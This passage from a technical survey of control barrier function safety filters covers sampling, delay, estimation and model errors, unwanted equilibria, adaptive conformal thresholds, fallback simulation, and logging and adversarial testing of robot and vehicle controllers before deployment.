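*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the condition only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety, and adds a margin to the condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead predicts h at the next sample and adds a margin for the time in between. This margin is at least the steepest slope of h times the fastest motion of the state times the cycle time T. For the car at speeds up to 10 m/s, this is 2.5 m with a 0.1 s cycle and 0.25 m with a 0.01 s cycle. Such a general bound can be far larger than the 5 cm the car needs. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*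 (2023) allows a small violation and proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged region if the hold error is small enough.

A delay between measurement and action is often worse than a slow cycle. If a car coasting at 10 m/s responds 0.1 s late, it travels another metre before braking. At 10.5 m from an obstacle, it can still stop if it brakes hard immediately, but not if it brakes 0.1 s later. If the delay is known, the filter can predict the state at the moment the action takes effect and use that state in the CBF-QP. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) also computes the safe set for a backup controller that, like the real controller, updates only once per cycle.

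### Errors in the estimated state

If the car is 12 m from the wall and the estimator reports 10 m/s when the true speed is 10.5 m/s, the filter computes h = 2 instead of the true 0.98. It therefore requires braking of at least 4 m/s², when the correct minimum is 4.5 m/s².

Random errors are easy to see in a log because h jumps between cycles by more than the motion could cause. A constant error doesn't cause jumps, so finding it requires an independent measurement. If a bound on the error is known, the filter can use the worst-case state within that bound, or a robust condition like the one by Lindemann and colleagues.

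Harms and colleagues tested the effects of noise and delay in 1,000 simulated runs among randomly placed pillars. The nominal policy accelerated forwards throughout, so every run would have ended in a collision without the filter. The table gives the share of collision-free runs.

| Disturbance | 3 pillars | 5 pillars | 10 pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| 2 cm of LiDAR noise | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
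| 2 cm of noise and 0.1 s of delay | 95.0% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

Noise did not reduce the success rate. The filter keeps only the shortest distance in each direction, so noise makes obstacles seem closer. The delay raised the collision rate to between 1.7% and 5%. Even without disturbance, up to 3% of runs ended in a collision, so the barrier was not valid everywhere.

### Errors in the model

Suppose the model gives the car a maximum braking deceleration of 5 m/s², but worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s now takes 12.5 m, so at that speed, 12 m from the wall, the car can no longer avoid a crash. The filter still computes h = 2 and requires braking of 4 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. As the car gets closer, the filter requires more braking than they can deliver. The computed h reaches zero only when the car is 2 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at 2 m/s.

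The usual check, comparing the predicted change in h with the measured one, would not reveal this fault during gentle driving, because the model is correct up to 4 m/s². The designer has to test the brakes at full force, with the heaviest load and on the worst surface the car is likely to meet. With a guaranteed deceleration of 4 m/s², the barrier becomes d − v²/8, which is negative at 12 m. If the barrier is learned, the designer has to retrain it with the lower limit, because changing the limit only in the CBF-QP doesn't move the edge of the barrier's safe region.

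### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a machine safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that a filter can create new equilibria, where the machine stops short of its goal, as well as endless loops and unbounded trajectories. Some of these equilibria are stable, so the machine returns to them after a small push.

Suppose a robot is commanded to head straight for a goal behind a long wall. The filter removes the part of the commanded motion that points into the wall, and the rest carries the robot along the wall to the point opposite the goal. There, all of the commanded motion points into the wall, so the filter removes it and the robot stops. The robot can also stop in front of a round obstacle, but that stopping point is unstable, and a small sideways push sends the robot around the obstacle.

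The log shows the robot standing still or repeating a loop while the filter keeps making large corrections. The paper shows that designers can find the unwanted equilibria in advance by solving an algebraic equation. It also gives examples where stable unwanted equilibria exist for a wide range of nominal controllers and filter settings, so tuning α may not help. A planner that finds a way around the wall addresses the cause.

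### Adjusting the threshold from observed errors

Most of these remedies require a designer to know the size of the error in advance. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, estimate it in operation. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), is for safety critics that switch to a fallback policy. Instead of a fixed threshold, it uses one that rises when the critic has been too optimistic. It works as follows:

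1. After each action, compute the target value from the discounted Bellman equation, using the new observation. Record by how much the critic's prediction exceeded it.
2. Choose an allowance q that covers a share 1 − η_t of the recorded errors.
3. Accept the next nominal action only if its predicted value, minus q, is still high enough.
4. Update η_t with η_{t+1} = η_t + κ(η − e_t), where e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded its allowance and 0 otherwise.

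Here η is the error rate the designer accepts, and κ sets how fast the filter adapts. With η = 0.2 and κ = 0.05, as in one of the experiments, each excessive error lowers η_t by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an excessive error.

Huriot and colleagues prove that the long-run share of excessive errors approaches η. If η_t starts at 0.2, the share over 1,000 steps is at most 21.7%. The proof needs no assumption about how the environment changes, but the guarantee is limited in three ways:

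- It concerns the critic's own values, not actual collisions. If a camera misses an obstacle, the prediction and the target can both be wrong by the same amount, and ACoFi records no error.
- It counts errors over all steps. If the filter uses the nominal policy in only half of them, up to 40% of those steps could have an excessive error with η = 0.2.
- It does not cover the fallback policy, which may itself be unsafe.

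The ACoFi experiments used a simulated car that had only images as input and had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with a negative learned value | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, η = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, η = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
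| ACoFi, η = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi reduced the number of steps with a negative value without using the fallback much more often, so it switched at better moments. But the learned value determines which steps count as unsafe in this table, so the results do not show how many collisions ACoFi prevented. Both kinds of filter cut the number of goals reached by about 80% or more.

### Simulating a fallback instead of trusting a network

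A filter can also compute its barrier online. In every cycle, *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fallback policy from the current state and uses the policy's safety value, the lowest margin along the simulated trajectory, as h. This needs no training, and if the machine changes, the designer only has to update the dynamics model.

The simulation has to be long enough to reach the point where the margin is lowest. The car needs 2 s to stop from 10 m/s. If the simulation covers only the first 1 s of braking from 9 m away, it ends with the car 1.5 m from the wall, and the filter classifies the state as safe even though a crash is certain. On a simulated Segway, the filter failed with a 5 s horizon but worked with 10 s.

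The simulation's time steps also introduce error in the gradient of h. If h is the lowest margin across all time steps, its gradient jumps whenever the lowest point moves from one step to the next. Knoedler and colleagues greatly reduce this error by fitting a smooth curve through the margins and using the curve's minimum.

To allow for model errors, the robust filter simulates the fallback under many random disturbances and uses the worst result. On a small real quadcopter, this filter ran 100 times per second on a laptop, with 64 simulations of 5 s each. With α(h) = 5h, it avoided the obstacle on all six test trajectories, while the version without simulated disturbances collided on all six. That version also avoided the obstacle when the constant in α was small enough, so a conservative α can hide a model error until the constant is increased.

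The robust filter accounts only for the disturbances it samples. In a simulated race car, it reduced the crash rate from 80% to 9%, while the non-robust version reduced it to 12%.

Backup barrier functions avoid the horizon problem because their manoeuvre ends in a backup set. In the version by Turpin-Aguayo and colleagues, the backup manoeuvre always satisfies the program's constraints, so a machine that starts in the safe set always has a feasible action. On their linear aircraft model, solving the program took up to 22 ms, which would be too slow for a 100 Hz loop.

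Simulation avoids the errors of a trained network, but it depends on the model and on a good fallback policy. It is the safer choice when both are available and there is time to simulate. A network is more useful when the filter has to work from images, when the processor is slow, or when every simple fallback is too cautious. Designers can also check a network by simulating the fallback offline from logged states. If the network gives a state a positive value but the simulation ends in a failure, that state needs further examination.

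### What to log and test before deployment

A filter's designer should log the following quantities in every cycle, along with the estimated state and the value of h.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Largest available ḣ, plus α(h) | Negative while h ≥ 0 | Invalid barrier |
| Slack | Above the solver's tolerance | No feasible action, or too small a weight |
| Size of L_g h | Near zero while h is small | Action has no effect on h |
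| Sent action minus nominal action | Jumps back and forth | Chattering |
| Sent action minus nominal action | Stays large while the task stalls | Unwanted equilibrium |
| Time from measurement to action | Occasional long delays | Overloaded processor or slow sensor |
| Measured h minus predicted h | Negative on average | Model error or delay |

Tests should include nominal policies that try to cause a failure. For example, the filter on the car with the 0.1 s cycle always keeps a coasting driver off the wall, because the command never includes throttle, but it lets a driver at full throttle hit the wall. A simple adversarial policy always picks the allowed action that lowers h fastest. Where L_g h is zero, every action changes h at the same rate, so the policy should push the machine at full power there. Tests can also use a human who tries to crash the machine, as in the forest flight, or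 an agent trained by reinforcement learning to defeat the filter.

The designer should run each of these policies from states near the edge of the region as well as from ordinary ones. They can then add delay and sensor noise and weaken the actuators, making each change larger until the filter fails. The real safety margin is the gap between normal operating conditions and the point of failure. The tests should start in simulation and then move to the machine, at low speed or with soft obstacles.

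*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports a broad test of a filter for adaptive cruise control, covering several families of driving policies, four physical conditions and two scenarios for the car ahead. A run counts as safe only if the car keeps the required headway and never collides. The paper warns against comparing comfort or efficiency between filters when some runs end early in a collision, because the missing part of a run can make the less safe filter look better.
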